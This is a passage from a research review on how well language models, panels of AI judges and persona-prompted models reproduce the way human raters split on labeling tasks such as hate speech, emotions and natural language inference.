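In half the setups, the model wrote an estimate of the share of raters who would choose a label. In the other half, it predicted the most likely human label ten times, and the researchers counted its answers. The written estimates were closer to the human split than the counts were in 98% of comparisons on high-disagreement items, and they ranked items better in 95% of comparisons on random ones. They were better at identifying the majority label in only 28%.

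Much of this gap comes from the question the model is asked. A model that always knew the majority label would give it every time, and so would predict no disagreement. On high-disagreement comments about negative emotions, Llama-3.3-70B's sampled answers had an average distance of 0.495 when it answered directly and saw no examples. A labeler that gave the same answer each time it was asked about a comment, and matched the majority on half the comments, would score 0.5.

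Step-by-step reasoning helped the ordinary chat models, bringing their written estimates closer to the human split in 70% of comparisons on high-disagreement items and 72% on random ones. Reasoning models, which developers train on problems with checkable answers such as mathematics and coding, did worse than their ordinary counterparts, beating them in only 18% of 50 comparisons on high-disagreement items. Forcing the reasoning models to think for longer rarely made a significant difference.

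To find out why, Ni and colleagues read 40 hate-speech posts on which the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and the ordinary model DeepSeek-V3 gave very different estimates. In 85% of cases, R1's reasoning focused on the labeling guidelines, as if everyone would apply them the same way. When posts attacked "the left", for example, R1 didn't count the left as a protected group, while V3 allowed for left-wing readers who might take offense. They suspect that training on problems with a single right answer encourages R1's approach. But of the five reasoning models, only R1, the largest, had that training. The other four learned to imitate R1's output, so the experiment tests a style of reasoning as much as a training method.

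Larger models were not reliably better at predicting disagreement. Performance rose with size in 87% of settings for predicting majority labels, 73% for ranking items by disagreement, and only 57% for matching the split on high-disagreement items. Adding examples to the prompt also had mixed effects. It improved the ranking of hate-speech posts in 80% of comparisons, but moved estimates for random HelpSteer2 items further from the human split in every comparison.

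### Always answering 50%

Win rates compare the models with each other and don't show whether any of them did well. A useful baseline is a program that always answers "50%". On the high-disagreement items, the true share always lies between one third and two thirds, so this program is never off by more than one sixth (0.167).

The program's largest possible error is even smaller on the emotion datasets. GoEmotions comments have at most five raters, so only 2-to-2 and 3-to-2 votes qualify. The program's error is 0 on a 2-to-2 vote and 0.1 on a 3-to-2 vote.

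The table compares this program with the models' written estimates. The ranges for the language models cover the five datasets, with and without examples, after averaging over model sizes. ModernBERT and DeBERTa are much smaller models that Ni and colleagues trained on human ratings to predict the share directly.

| Method | Average distance on high-disagreement items |
|---|---|
| Always answering 50% | At most 0.167 (at most 0.10 on emotions) |
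| Chat models, answering directly | 0.22 to 0.29 |
| Chat models, reasoning step by step | 0.19 to 0.28 |
| Reasoning models | 0.22 to 0.29 |
| ModernBERT | 0.09 to 0.25 |
| DeBERTa | 0.11 to 0.26 |

None of the 150 written-estimate results for individual language models beat the constant answer. The lowest error was 0.156, on ambiguous emotions, where the constant's error is at most 0.10. The small fine-tuned models did better than the language models on four of the datasets, but they came close to the constant only on HelpSteer2.

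The models' predictions may still have carried some information about how raters vote. On an item that everyone agrees about, an answer of 50% is wrong by 0.5, so the constant would do badly on most ordinary data. The high-disagreement set also favors answers near 50% because the researchers selected its items by the votes they received. If a post would divide the whole population 80 to 20, five raters will still split 3 to 2, in one direction or the other, about 26% of the time, and the post would then be included in the set. A model that correctly predicted 20% would have an error of 0.2 or 0.4 on that post, while the constant would have an error of 0.1.

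The 18% win rate is therefore good evidence that reasoning models give more extreme estimates, but not that they are worse at finding contested items. On the random items, they ranked disagreement better than their counterparts in 40% of comparisons, which is not significantly different from 50%. Their estimates were closer to the human split in 62% of comparisons, probably because people agree on most of those items, which makes an extreme estimate correct.

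### Ranking items by disagreement

ModernBERT had the lowest distance in the table, 0.094 on HelpSteer2. But on random HelpSteer2 items, its correlation with human variance was 0.003, and DeBERTa's was 0.020. With 1,000 items, the standard error is about 0.03, so neither model showed any ability to distinguish pairs that raters disagreed on from pairs they agreed on. Both probably predicted near 50% for almost every pair, which would give a low distance on items selected because raters were divided. The language models did somewhat better, with average correlations of 0.10 to 0.18. The highest was 0.23, from DeepSeek-V3 with step-by-step reasoning.

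Splits in HelpSteer2 can be predicted to some extent. In *Diverging Preferences*, a model that predicted the share of raters giving each score detected divided pairs with an AUROC of 0.648. The failure on HelpSteer2 may have occurred because Ni and colleagues had only 1,250 of its items for training.

On the other four datasets, DeBERTa ranked disagreement better than any of the language models. Its correlation was 0.55 for hate speech, against 0.46 for the best language model, and 0.53 for negative emotions, against 0.44. It had been trained on 2,000 items per task, each with at least four ratings. These results are much stronger evidence than the distances on high-disagreement items for the researchers' conclusion that human labels are valuable for predicting disagreement.

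Even a perfect forecast would have a correlation below 1, because four or five votes are a noisy measure of how divided people are. If half the items split the population 60/40 and the other half 90/10, and five people rated each item, a model that predicted every true split exactly would reach a correlation of only 0.60. The real datasets contain a different mix of splits, so 0.60 isn't their actual maximum, but a correlation of 0.55 may be closer to the best possible result than it looks.

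All these language models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones have come much closer to human distributions on some opinion surveys.

### Emotion labels and uncertainty about them

Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, tested four fairly small models, including the more recent GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each model labeled each of 2,000 GoEmotions comments 40 times, at several temperatures, choosing from 28 labels. The researchers compared the entropy of each model's answers with the entropy of the human labels. The rank correlations were between 0.20 and 0.24 for these four models, and 0.47 for RoBERTa, a small model fine-tuned on GoEmotions.

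The models reproduced the labels themselves well only for some emotions. The correlation between how often people and a model chose "gratitude" for a comment was 0.63 to 0.76, depending on the model. For "realization" it was 0.06 to 0.18. Grateful people usually write "thank you", but a reader has to infer from context that a writer has just realized something.

Cautious answers also led to low errors here. Qwen3-8B came closest to the human label distributions, partly because it chose "neutral" too often, but its entropy tracked human entropy hardly better than the other models' did. Inoshita and colleagues found the same pattern on EmoBank, a set of sentences that people had rated from 1 to 5 for qualities such as pleasantness. Qwen3-8B had the lowest average error of the four models because its ratings stayed near the middle of the scale. The standard deviation of its ratings was 0.24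 to 0.34, compared with 0.48 to 0.68 for people's ratings. GPT-5.4-mini had a larger average error but was better at telling pleasant sentences from unpleasant ones.

The experiment probably understates what the models could predict, because the researchers never asked them to estimate how people would divide. The prompt also allowed several emotions per answer, so a model that listed the same three every time would have high entropy even though its answers never varied. RoBERTa's lead may be too large, because the researchers drew their comments from the whole corpus and RoBERTa had trained on part of it. But Ni and colleagues tested on separate items and found a similar advantage for models that had learned from human ratings.

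### Evidence that models register contested items

AI judges match people less often on items that divide people. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) had five people and an AI judge score, from 1 to 5, how well the content of a chatbot's next turn in a conversation matched the turn a professional scriptwriter had written. The judge gave the raters' most common score on 63% of the items where all five agreed, 38% where three or four agreed, and 34% where only two did. For a judge that answered yes or no, the rates were 93%, 80% and 76%.

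Subasic and colleagues conclude that human disagreement is a valid measure of how difficult an item is. However, a judge would show this pattern even if it were equally confident about every item, because when only two of five raters chose the most common score, another five might well have favored a different one. A model's answers have to change in some way on contested items to show that it detects the difficulty.

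In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) took 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies and had 13 models label them using a codebook, a written set of labeling rules. The three researchers independently labeled the same texts. In one text, from a parliamentary debate, a speaker thanked a colleague for "such an effective campaign", and the researchers had to decide whether this counted as emotive rhetoric. Across the 100 texts in that study, they agreed no more often than chance would predict.

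The measure of disagreement between models was 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that chose a given label. With 13 models, this is 0 if all agree, 0.14 if one differs and 0.26 if two do. In the seven studies where the human coders agreed most, the models' average disagreement was 0.075 on texts that the coders labeled unanimously and 0.250 on texts that split them. In the other seven studies, the averages were 0.085 and 0.239.

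Specialists also disagreed about the texts that divided the models. For two of the studies, Nakamura and colleagues recruited experts, two or three per study. The experts agreed with each other 93% of the time on texts where the models mostly agreed, and 60% on texts where the models were most divided. The figures come from only 20 texts per study, but they make it less likely that the three coders had simply misunderstood unfamiliar subjects.

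The models disagreed on the texts that people disagreed on, but their disagreement rose less than people's in the harder studies. In the seven studies with higher human agreement, two coders gave different labels to 13% of texts, and the averages above imply that two models did so for about 12%. In the seven harder studies, the rate rose to 25% for the coders but only to about 15% for the models.

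A single model often gave the same label on every run, even for texts that split the coders. The researchers ran seven open-weight models ten times on every text with random sampling. GPT-OSS-20B changed its label at least once on 41% of the texts that split the coders and 11% of the others. Gemma 3 27B did so on 2% and 1%, respectively.

*How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, by Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), gave models an explicit way to express doubt. Three annotators with legal training read 220 US Supreme Court opinions and answered 14 questions about each, such as whether it relied on a law's text or its purpose. They could choose either side or "Unknown/Hard to Say". Ten recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered the same questions. Every model chose "Hard to Say" more often when the annotators split 2 to 1 than when they were unanimous, and more often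 still when all three gave different answers.

Part of this pattern follows from how the test works. With three options, all three annotators can differ only if one of them chose "Hard to Say". The models' instructions reserved that option for opinions with no relevant evidence or with balanced evidence, so a model might choose it because an opinion never mentions precedent, not as a prediction that lawyers would disagree. Zheng and colleagues also found that the most common mismatch for seven of the ten models was choosing "Hard to Say" where an annotator had picked a side. The option works as a warning of disagreement, but it doesn't show how many people would choose each side.

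The political science and legal tests are about applying a definition to a text, so they mainly show that models can detect ambiguity. In one of the political science studies, a clearer codebook raised the coders' agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) from 0.27 to 0.64. Neither test shows whether models would identify an item that is clear but divides people by their values.

### How a model can detect difficulty but miss the split

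Suppose people call a post hate speech when it is harsher than their own limit. A post above everyone's limit gets a unanimous vote, and a post near the average limit divides people. Now suppose a group of models has the same average limit, but their limits vary only a quarter as much. The table shows the results if both sets of limits follow a bell curve. Harshness is the distance above the average limit, in standard deviations of the human limits.

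| Harshness of the post | People who call it hate speech | Models that do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 98% |
| 1 | 84% | Almost 100% |

The models correctly rank these posts by how much they divide people, with the most disagreement over the first post and the least over the last. But the models split 84/16 on a post that splits people 60/40, and they are almost unanimous on one that splits people 69/31. Repeated runs of a single model may vary even less, as they did with Gemma.

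It would also damage the ranking if the models' average limit differed from people's. If it were half a unit higher, the models would split evenly over the post that 69% of people call hate speech, and most of them would accept the post that splits people evenly.

A model can judge from the text alone that a post is borderline. But the share of raters who choose each label also depends on who the raters are, as it did for the "lynching tree" conversation in DICES. To predict that share, a model needs information about how people have answered similar questions, either from its training text or from human ratings.

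## Whether a panel of AI judges restores the missing spread

A single model often gives a text the same label every time, but Nakamura and colleagues found that labels from different models vary most on the texts that people also disagree about. A developer might therefore replace a crowd of raters with a panel of AI judges and use the split in the panel's votes to estimate the split among people. This works only if models differ in roughly the way people do.

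### How many people a panel is worth

Li and colleagues tested 32 models from ten companies, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, on ChaosNLI, where 100 people had labeled every item. Each model gave one label to each of 1,000 items from SNLI, MNLI and αNLI. They then compared the share of models that chose each label with the share of people who did, and measured error as the squared difference between the two shares, summed over the labels.

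To interpret this error, they asked how many randomly chosen people would do equally well. Suppose an item has human shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A sample of one person puts 100% on a single label. If that person chooses the first label, the error is 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.26. For the second and third labels, it is 0.86 and 1.26. The expected error for one person, J, is 0.6 × 0.26 + 0.3 × 0.86 + 0.1 × 1.26 = 0.54. J always equals 1 minus the sum of the squared shares.

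If one person's expected error is J, the average vote of m independent people has expected error J/m. A panel with error E therefore has the same expected error as J/E people. A panel that votes unanimously for the first label has an error of 0.26, so it is equivalent to 0.54/0.26, or about 2.1 people, whether it has three judges or 3,000. The expected error for 32 randomly chosen people would be 0.017.

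A panel can score above 1 without detecting any disagreement. The unanimous panel scores 2.1 by finding the most popular label. With two labels, a panel that always gives the majority's answer is worth p/(1 − p) people, where p is the majority's share. That is 9 people on a 90/10 item and 1.5 on a 60/40 item.

### What 32 models recovered

Li and colleagues average J and E over all the items in a dataset, then divide. The table gives the results as numbers of people. The values for one and five judges come from their formula for the average error of smaller panels drawn at random from the same 32 models.

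| Dataset | One judge | Five judges | All 32 judges | Projected ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 1.0 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| SNLI | 1.3 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| αNLI | 1.2 | 2.6 | 3.4 | 3.7 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few judges. Adding 27 more to a panel of five is equivalent to adding between 0.4 and 1 person, and doubling the panel from 32 to 64 would add about 0.1 of a person at most. The ceilings assume that new models resemble the existing ones, so they don't rule out a better panel of a different kind of model.

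Adding judges helps only up to a point, because averaging cancels only the errors that judges don't share. On MNLI, the average judge has an error of about 0.43, and about 0.19 of that remains however many similar judges join the panel. All 32 judges rejected the most popular human label on 38 of the 1,000 MNLI items. If their errors were independent, we would expect this on fewer than one item. Li and colleagues note that difficult items can also make errors cluster, so the pattern doesn't prove that the models share a flaw.

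A panel worth 2.3 people also differs from an actual sample of two or three people because it would repeat most of its errors if used again. A new sample of people would make different errors, which average out as more people answer. Correcting the panel for a constant lean toward some labels, such as choosing "neither" too often, would remove little of its error, since that lean accounted for only 11% of the error on MNLI, 5% on SNLI and 0.1% on αNLI.

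On a more socially contested task, labeling online comments as toxic or not, the panel was worth even less, at 1.5 people. Li and colleagues had 32 judges, not all of them the same models, label 1,000 comments, each rated by at least 50 people. But they drew equal numbers of comments from five levels of human toxicity ratings, so many of the comments had divided the human raters, and any panel that tends to vote together will be worth little on such comments.

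### Nine judges and two effective votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had already found a low limit with nine judges from seven model families. Kohli counted a judge as wrong whenever it chose a label other than the most popular human one, and measured how strongly the judges' errors were correlated. If k judges have an average error correlation of φ, their number of effective votes is

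k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

On MNLI, the correlation φ was 0.391, so the nine judges had 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could raise this to at most 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The results were similar on SNLI (2.35 effective votes) and αNLI (2.48).

The nine-judge panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the MNLI items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. The best single judge beat the panel on SNLI, by 84.2% to 77.7%, and on αNLI, by 91.2% to 88.7%. When all nine judges agreed on an MNLI item, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if judges of the same quality erred independently. Dawid and Skene's model, which improves on majority vote when raters err independently, lowered the panel's accuracy on MNLI to 70.7%.

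These figures count any answer other than the most popular label as an error, but some of those answers are reasonable. All nine judges were wrong on 51 MNLI items, but on 22 of those no label was chosen by even half the people. On average across the 51 items, 35% of people had chosen the panel's answer. Ambiguous sentences make people's errors correlate too. Kohli simulated panels of ten people by drawing labels from the human distributions, and these panels had only 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes. The fair comparison for the judges' two or so effective votes is therefore four to six, not nine. Ambiguity doesn't explain the whole gap, though, because the judges had only 2.67 effective votes on items where at least 80% of people agreed.

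Kohli also compared the panel's nine votes with the full human distribution. The panel was least accurate on the items where people disagreed most, which are the ones where a developer would most want to know how people split. The average total variation distance was 0.19 on the third of MNLI items with the most human agreement, 0.26 on the middle third and 0.35 on the third with the least. For comparison, nine randomly chosen people would have an average distance of about 0.17 on an item with human shares of 60/30/10.

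### Choosing judges that make different errors

Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. In Kohli's panel, each of the three pairs with the most similar errors combined models from different companies. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Li and colleagues compared random nine-judge panels with panels that had at most one judge per company. The diversity of errors was almost the same on MNLI and differed slightly on the other two datasets.

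Using the same model with a new prompt helps even less. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of AI labels for e-commerce, used 21 judge configurations, some of which came from the same model family. Errors correlated at an average of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families, and the 21 configurations provided about 2.6 effective votes. The panel still outperformed each of its members, so a panel with few effective votes can be useful. Asking Kohli's judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike, reducing their effective votes from 2.18 to 1.94.

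Li and colleagues had more success when they chose panel members by how their errors combined. They began with the five most accurate judges on a dataset and replaced at most two. On MNLI, they replaced Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.7-plus, ranked second and fifth for accuracy, with GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Haiku 4.5, ranked 18th and 24th. The panel's value rose from 2.1 to 2.5 people, exceeding the value of all 32 judges together, and its majority vote became 0.8 points more accurate. Across the four datasets and panels of five and seven judges, swaps chosen to make errors more diverse raised the panel's value by 11% to 33%.

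A less accurate judge can improve a panel if it dissents on the items that divide people, because the goal is to match the distribution of human labels. On the 60/30/10 item, five votes for the first label have an error of 0.26. If one judge switches to the second label, the panel's shares become 80/20/0 and the error falls to 0.06, the error expected from nine human raters. But on an item where people split 95/5 between two labels, one dissenting vote in five raises the error from 0.005 to 0.045.

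For this reason, a panel's diversity alone is a poor guide to how well it recovers the human shares. Measured by how varied their errors were, the 32 judges were comparable to 4.2 people on MNLI and 6.5 on the other two datasets. Those figures are nearly twice as high as the ones for recovering the human shares. On αNLI, more diverse panels recovered those shares only slightly better than less diverse panels of the same size.

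Li and colleagues evaluated the improved panels on the same items they had used to choose the panels, so the gains may be smaller on new items. A developer repeating the selection also needs the distribution of human ratings for a sample of items, because the judges' votes alone can't show which of their disagreements match those among people.

### Agreement with each other and agreement with people

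Developers without human labels may take agreement among AI judges as evidence that the judges are right. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, tested this assumption on questions from Indian communities with 42 judges, many of them differently tuned versions of the same three models. In the main comparison, five judges (including GPT-4, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1) and three human raters scored the same 1,182 chatbot answers to questions about health, finance and everyday life in eight Indian languages.

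Mukherjee and colleagues classify task quality (whether an answer does what the question requires) as checkable and the other two criteria as subjective. The table gives the average correlation in scores between two judges, between a judge and a person, and between two people.

| Criterion | Two judges | Judge and person | Two people | Judge–person agreement as a share of agreement between people |
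|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.418 | 0.474 | 88% |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.207 | 0.357 | 58% |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.239 | 0.364 | 66% |

On linguistic acceptability, the judges agree with each other about as much as people do (correlations of 0.356 and 0.357), but the correlation between judges and people is only 0.207. People therefore share a standard that the judges partly miss. All three correlations are needed to see this, because a developer who saw only the first two might conclude that the judges could replace the raters, and one who saw only the third might blame noisy human ratings.

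Judges and people must also be compared against the same reference. Researchers often compare a judge with the average of several raters, which is easier to match than any one rater because individual quirks partly cancel. If three raters correlate at 0.474 with each other, using their average raises a judge's correlation by a factor of √3/√(1 + 2 × 0.474), or 1.24. On task quality, the judges' correlation rises from 0.418 with individual raters to 0.519 with the average. The judges would then seem better than human raters, who correlate at 0.474 with each other, even though the judges' correlation with individual raters is 12% lower than that.

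Even the 88% leaves plenty of room for improvement. If each rating combines a standard that everyone shares with an independent personal part, a judge that applied the shared standard perfectly would correlate with an individual rater at √0.474, or about 0.69, compared with 0.474 between two human raters.

Some items illustrate a possible reason for the difference. All five judges and all three raters gave full marks for task quality when the question was which documents a person needs to open a bank account. Mukherjee and colleagues contrast this with health questions from a separate dataset, including one from a user who asks how to complain about a local health center that demands money. They report that models favored detailed instructions for filing a complaint, while people also wanted an answer to acknowledge that the user might fear retaliation and still depend on the center. The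 researchers picked these examples by hand to illustrate the explanation, not to test it.

It is less clear that the split between checkable and subjective criteria explains the results. Only one criterion counts as checkable, but the hallucination score, which records whether an answer contains unsupported claims, is also largely factual. Ratings of linguistic acceptability depend on how well a judge knows Odia or Malayalam, so a low correlation may reflect weak language skills rather than a different opinion. The gap between the judges' agreement with each other and their agreement with people also varied by language, from 0.227 in Bengali to 0.005 in Telugu.

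### Averaging the judges' scores

Mukherjee and colleagues also averaged the scores of up to five judges. To compare the judges fairly with a human rater, they held out one rater at a time and measured how well that rater and the judges each matched the average of the other two. They report the results as angles, which the table converts to correlations.

| Criterion | One judge | Two judges | Five judges | Projected limit | One held-out rater |
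|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Hallucinations | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.44 |

Two AI judges are enough to beat a single person on task quality. On the other two criteria, five judges do worse than one person, and Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that no number of these judges would match one person. That conclusion depends on their assumption that each added judge yields about 0.6 times the improvement of the previous one.

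The benefit of averaging normally declines more slowly. As a panel of equally correlated judges grows, its correlation with people's average score approaches the single-judge correlation divided by the square root of the correlation between judges. This gives 0.25/√0.356 = 0.42 for linguistic acceptability and 0.29/√0.349 = 0.49 for hallucinations. By this estimate, a very large panel would come close to one rater on linguistic acceptability and slightly overtake one on hallucinations. A panel of hundreds of judges that does about as well as one person is a weak replacement for a crowd. The test also measures only how well a panel predicts people's average score, so even a high correlation wouldn't show that the panel's votes divide as people's do.

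### What fine-tuning changed

If the judges share a standard that differs from people's, training them on human ratings might correct it. Mukherjee and colleagues tried this with three open models, Sarvam-M, Gemma 3 and Aya Expanse, on the community-health dataset. They trained the models on 5,683 human ratings of answers to other questions, and trained some versions on human preferences between pairs of answers as well. The models then scored 405 new answers for clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness.

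Before training, the models gave most answers similar scores. The standard deviation of their scores across answers was 0.32 times that of people's scores. After both kinds of training, the ratio was 1.08. These ratios measure how much scores vary from one answer to another, not how much raters disagree about a single answer.

The scores now varied as much as people's did, but often on different answers. Suppose people score three answers 0, 1 and 2, and a model scores them 2, 0 and 1. The spread is identical, but the correlation is −0.5. In the experiment, the average correlation with human scores rose only from 0.081 to 0.132. Mukherjee and colleagues estimate that at most 3.5% of the change in any model's scores, measured by squared size, moved them toward the human pattern. After fine-tuning, the correlation fell from 0.134 to 0.079.

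Putting human-rated examples in the prompt, without any training, raised the average correlation to 0.122, slightly less than training did, but the effect depended on the model. With up to three examples, Sarvam-M's correlation rose from 0.106 to 0.184, compared with 0.136 after both kinds of training. Aya Expanse's correlation rose only from 0.011 to 0.019 with examples, but reached 0.107 with training. A trained version of Sarvam-M given three examples also reached 0.184 and improved on all four criteria, whereas examples alone didn't improve its correlation on completeness. GPT-5.5 reached 0.123 without examples.

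The health data don't identify individual raters, so nobody can calculate how much they agreed on these answers. If they agreed very little, even an excellent judge would correlate weakly with their scores. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that training can make a model's scores look human without matching people's scores than of how far the models fall short.

### Similar distributions with different disagreements

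In *Label and Explanation Variation in LLM-Based Annotation*, Kulmizev, Lombart and colleagues (2026) obtained more encouraging results with natural language inference. They gave models the instructions human raters had received and treated each response as if it came from a separate participant. They produced variation in three ways: changing a model's sampling settings, using models of different sizes from one family, and pooling different models. The pooled models could produce label distributions similar to people's.

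However, the models also judged and disagreed in ways that people did not. A panel can match people on average and still mislead about particular items. Suppose people split 60/40 on one sentence and 90/10 on another, while a panel splits 90/10 on the first and 60/40 on the second. Over the two sentences, each label gets the same share of votes from the panel as from people. But a developer who used the panel to find ambiguous sentences would rewrite the second sentence, even though people disagreed more about the first.

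The models' explanations were longer than people's and much less varied in style. In this task, explanations can show whether two raters read a sentence differently or one of them made a mistake, as they did in VariErr. If models explain different labels in much the same way, their explanations may be less useful for understanding why people disagree. Kulmizev and colleagues conclude that models can help generate varied labels but should not simply replace human raters where the diversity of human judgment matters.

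### When adding models helps

Adding models is most useful when a developer wants one good label and doesn't know which model is best. Kohli's panel barely beat its best member on MNLI, but it was 4.5 points more accurate than its average member. The panel of 32 beat its average member by 2 to 5 points on the three ChaosNLI datasets. Finding the best judge requires human labels, so without them a panel is safer than an arbitrary choice of one model. Plaza-del-Arco, Nozza and Hovy (2023) found in *Wisdom of Instruction-Tuned Language Model Crowds* that pooling four models worked better than any one of them on five subjective tasks, although simple models trained on human labels did even better.

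A few models estimate how people split better than one does, provided that the developer keeps the share of votes for each label instead of reducing it to a majority. On ChaosNLI, five judges estimated the split as accurately as 1.9 to 2.8 people on average, compared with 1.0 to 1.3 for a single judge. Once a panel has a few judges, replacing a redundant one can help more than adding others. A developer who can afford five human labels per item would expect them to estimate the split more accurately than all 32 models.

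A developer can test whether a particular panel is worth using on a small set of items that each have several human ratings. The developer can calculate J/E on those items and check whether the panel agrees with individual raters nearly as much as the raters agree with each other. Any panel chosen this way needs to be tested on a second set of items, because the best of thousands of possible combinations will look good partly by luck.

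These studies provide little evidence about disagreements between demographic groups. ChaosNLI mainly tests different readings of a sentence, and the toxicity test compared the panel with all raters pooled together. If a chatbot's reply divides Black and White raters, as the "lynching tree" reply did in DICES, a split among models from different companies has no obvious connection to that division. Researchers usually try to imitate such divisions by prompting a model to answer as different kinds of people.

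## Simulating different raters with personas

Persona prompting tells a model to answer as a person with particular traits. A developer could use it to build a group of simulated raters with, for example, the same mix of ages, races and politics as the United States. The idea comes from political science, where Argyle, Busby and colleagues called it "silicon sampling" in *Out of One, Many* (2022).

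1. Turn a real survey respondent's record into a short description, such as "Politically, I am a strong Republican".
2. Add a question or an unfinished sentence, and have the model complete it.
3. Repeat this for everyone in a survey sample that matches the population.
4. Pool the answers.

In symbols, the pooled share for an answer is

P(answer) = Σ P(answer | description) × P(description)

The model supplies the first factor and the survey supplies the second. This corrects for a bias in the training text, most of which comes from the internet, because the people who write there are not typical of the population. Suppose 30% of younger people and 60% of older people support a policy, and the two groups are equally large. Overall support is then 45%. If younger people wrote 80% of the training text, a model that reproduced this text without a persona would give 36%.

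Argyle and colleagues tested the method on presidential votes, using the base model GPT-3. For the 2016 election, each description covered ten traits, including race, age, ideology and party, and ended with "In 2016, I voted for". The average probability of a vote for Donald Trump was 43.2%, while 47.7% of the real respondents voted for him. When the researchers converted each probability into a single vote, 87% of the votes matched those of the respondents. The match was 97% for strong partisans but only 62% for independents. In 2020, the match for independents was 53%, barely better than chance. Argyle and colleagues expected the pooled answers to match and did not claim that the model could simulate a specific person.

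### From votes to labels

Beck, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness*, applied persona prompts to labeling. One of their prompts, slightly reworded, reads:

> How would a white woman aged 25 to 34, with a master's degree and liberal politics, rate the toxicity of this text? Choose from "not toxic", "slightly toxic", "moderately toxic", "very toxic" and "extremely toxic".

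A prompt can describe a rater, such as a woman with particular traits, and then ask the model to rate the toxicity of a comment that calls people on welfare parasites. Pooling the labels from such prompts assumes that each label is a random draw from the answers that people with the described traits would give. If 40% of women with those traits would choose "very toxic", the model should choose it in about 40% of calls. In practice, models tend to repeat one answer for a given persona.

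The method also needs traits that predict the answer. Traits predict votes well because people who call themselves strong Republicans, for example, usually vote Republican. *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (Hu and Collier, 2024) found that respondents' traits and attitudes explained 72% of the variance in their votes in a survey of the 2012 US election. In ten labeling datasets, on subjects such as toxicity, politeness and irony, the recorded traits explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variance in labels. Differences between the texts explained another 20% to 73%, and the rest came from error and from individual differences that the recorded traits don't capture. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that demographic traits explained about 8% of the variance in whether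 raters labeled tweets as sexist.

These percentages probably understate what traits could predict. In Hu and Collier's regression, a trait shifts ratings in the same direction for every text. But in Sap and colleagues' data, raters' politics had opposite effects on ratings of anti-Black posts and of posts in African American English, and these effects partly cancel when one regression covers both kinds of post. That may be why traits and attitudes explained only 4.5% of the variance in that dataset.

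Even if group membership explains 10% of the variance in labels, most of the disagreement is within groups. Suppose 45% of one group and 75% of another, equally large group call a comment toxic. Overall, 60% do, so the variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Each group is 15 points from the average, so the variance between groups is 0.15² = 0.0225, or 9% of the total. Although a 30-point gap between groups is large, the other 91% of the variance is between people in the same group, and a persona that always labels a comment the same way can't reproduce any of that.

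### What adding a persona changes

Hu and Collier asked six large models to predict individual raters' labels in four datasets, with and without the rater's traits in the prompt. On the three datasets with five-point scales, including the traits reduced the average error by 0.05 to 0.22 points. But the share of variance that the predictions explained rose by 6 percentage points on one dataset and changed by 2 percentage points or less on the other three. GPT-4 did slightly worse with traits on three of the four datasets.

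Some of the gains can't have come from the traits themselves. Adding traits to the prompt raised the variance explained by Llama-2-70b's predictions on the Sap data from 17% to 40%, although traits explained only about 3% in the regression on the same sample. The longer prompt probably helped this base model understand the task.

Personas helped most when raters disagreed often but only slightly, as with ratings of 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3 on a scale from 0 to 4. They helped least when most raters agreed but a few gave very different ratings, such as 0, 4, 4, 4 and 0. Personas are therefore least useful to a developer who wants to preserve the views of a strongly dissenting minority.

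Beck and colleagues ran a larger comparison with 17 models and seven datasets. On the toxicity dataset, adding a rater's actual profile raised the two best models' accuracy in predicting that rater's labels, from 43% to 44% for one and from 42% to 45% for the other. Paraphrasing the instruction changed 10% of one model's labels and 15% of the other's, so the prompt's wording may matter as much as the persona.

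For each of the two models, pooling five personas' answers brought the distribution of labels closer to people's on six of the seven datasets. However, five of the datasets had no usable information about their raters, so the researchers borrowed profiles from the toxicity dataset. Since pooling also helped with borrowed profiles, the improvement can't depend entirely on matching the actual raters' traits. Part of it may come from having several varied answers.

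Developers might also use disagreement among personas to predict which items will divide people. The best model at this, Flan-T5, had an average F1 score of 0.62 (F1 balances missed cases against false alarms, and 1 is perfect). Beck and colleagues consider this promising, but a program that flagged every item as disputed would score the same if 45% of the items were disputed. That program would score higher on datasets with more disagreement, which is also where the models did best. The correlation between the amount of disagreement among personas and the amount among people was only 0.07.

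Results also depend on how researchers collect the answers. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, repeated the 2016 vote study and three other surveys with ten newer open models and eight ways of getting an answer. With these tuned models, reading the probability of the next token, as Argyle and colleagues had done, often predicted individual answers worse than making the model choose one of the listed options. The token method's answers also changed more when the researchers reordered or relabeled the options. For the larger models, agreement (kappa) after these changes was 0.27 with the token method and 0.74 with the forced choice.

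### Matching a group, its spread or a person

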